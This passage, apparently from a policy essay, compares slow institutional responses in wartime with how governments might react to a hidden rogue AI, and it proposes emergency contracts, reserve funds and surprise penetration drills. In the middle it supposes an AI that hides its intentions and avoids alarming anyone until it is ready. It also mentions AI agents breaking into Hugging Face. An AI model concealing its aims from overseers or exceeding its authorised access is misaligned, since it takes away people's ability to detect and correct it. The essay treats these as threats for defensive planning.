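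Institutions can take years to change even when the danger is obvious. Gates acted in 2007, four years after the invasion of Iraq, and recalled that no senior official supported him. Ukraine's marketplaces opened more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion. When AI is advancing quickly, few institutions could safely fall that far behind.

A rogue AI that stayed hidden would probably create much less urgency than either war. With no casualties to count or captured equipment to examine, officials would have to act on disputed evidence, as the committee in *AI 2027* does, and would probably move at a pace closer to Replicator's. An AI that understood this would have good reason to avoid alarming anyone until it was ready.

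Less careful systems might give people earlier warnings, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Governments could also prepare for a warning by signing contracts that take effect when a named official declares an emergency, and by setting aside money that they can spend without a new vote. Replicator's staff lost months looking for funds that such a reserve could have supplied.

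Drills could provide some of the feedback that Ukrainian units get from battle. A government could hire testers to break into water agencies without warning, give points to the agencies that catch them, and let the agencies spend those points on defensive tools. The testers would have to keep changing their methods, or the agencies would learn to catch them without getting much better at stopping real attackers.
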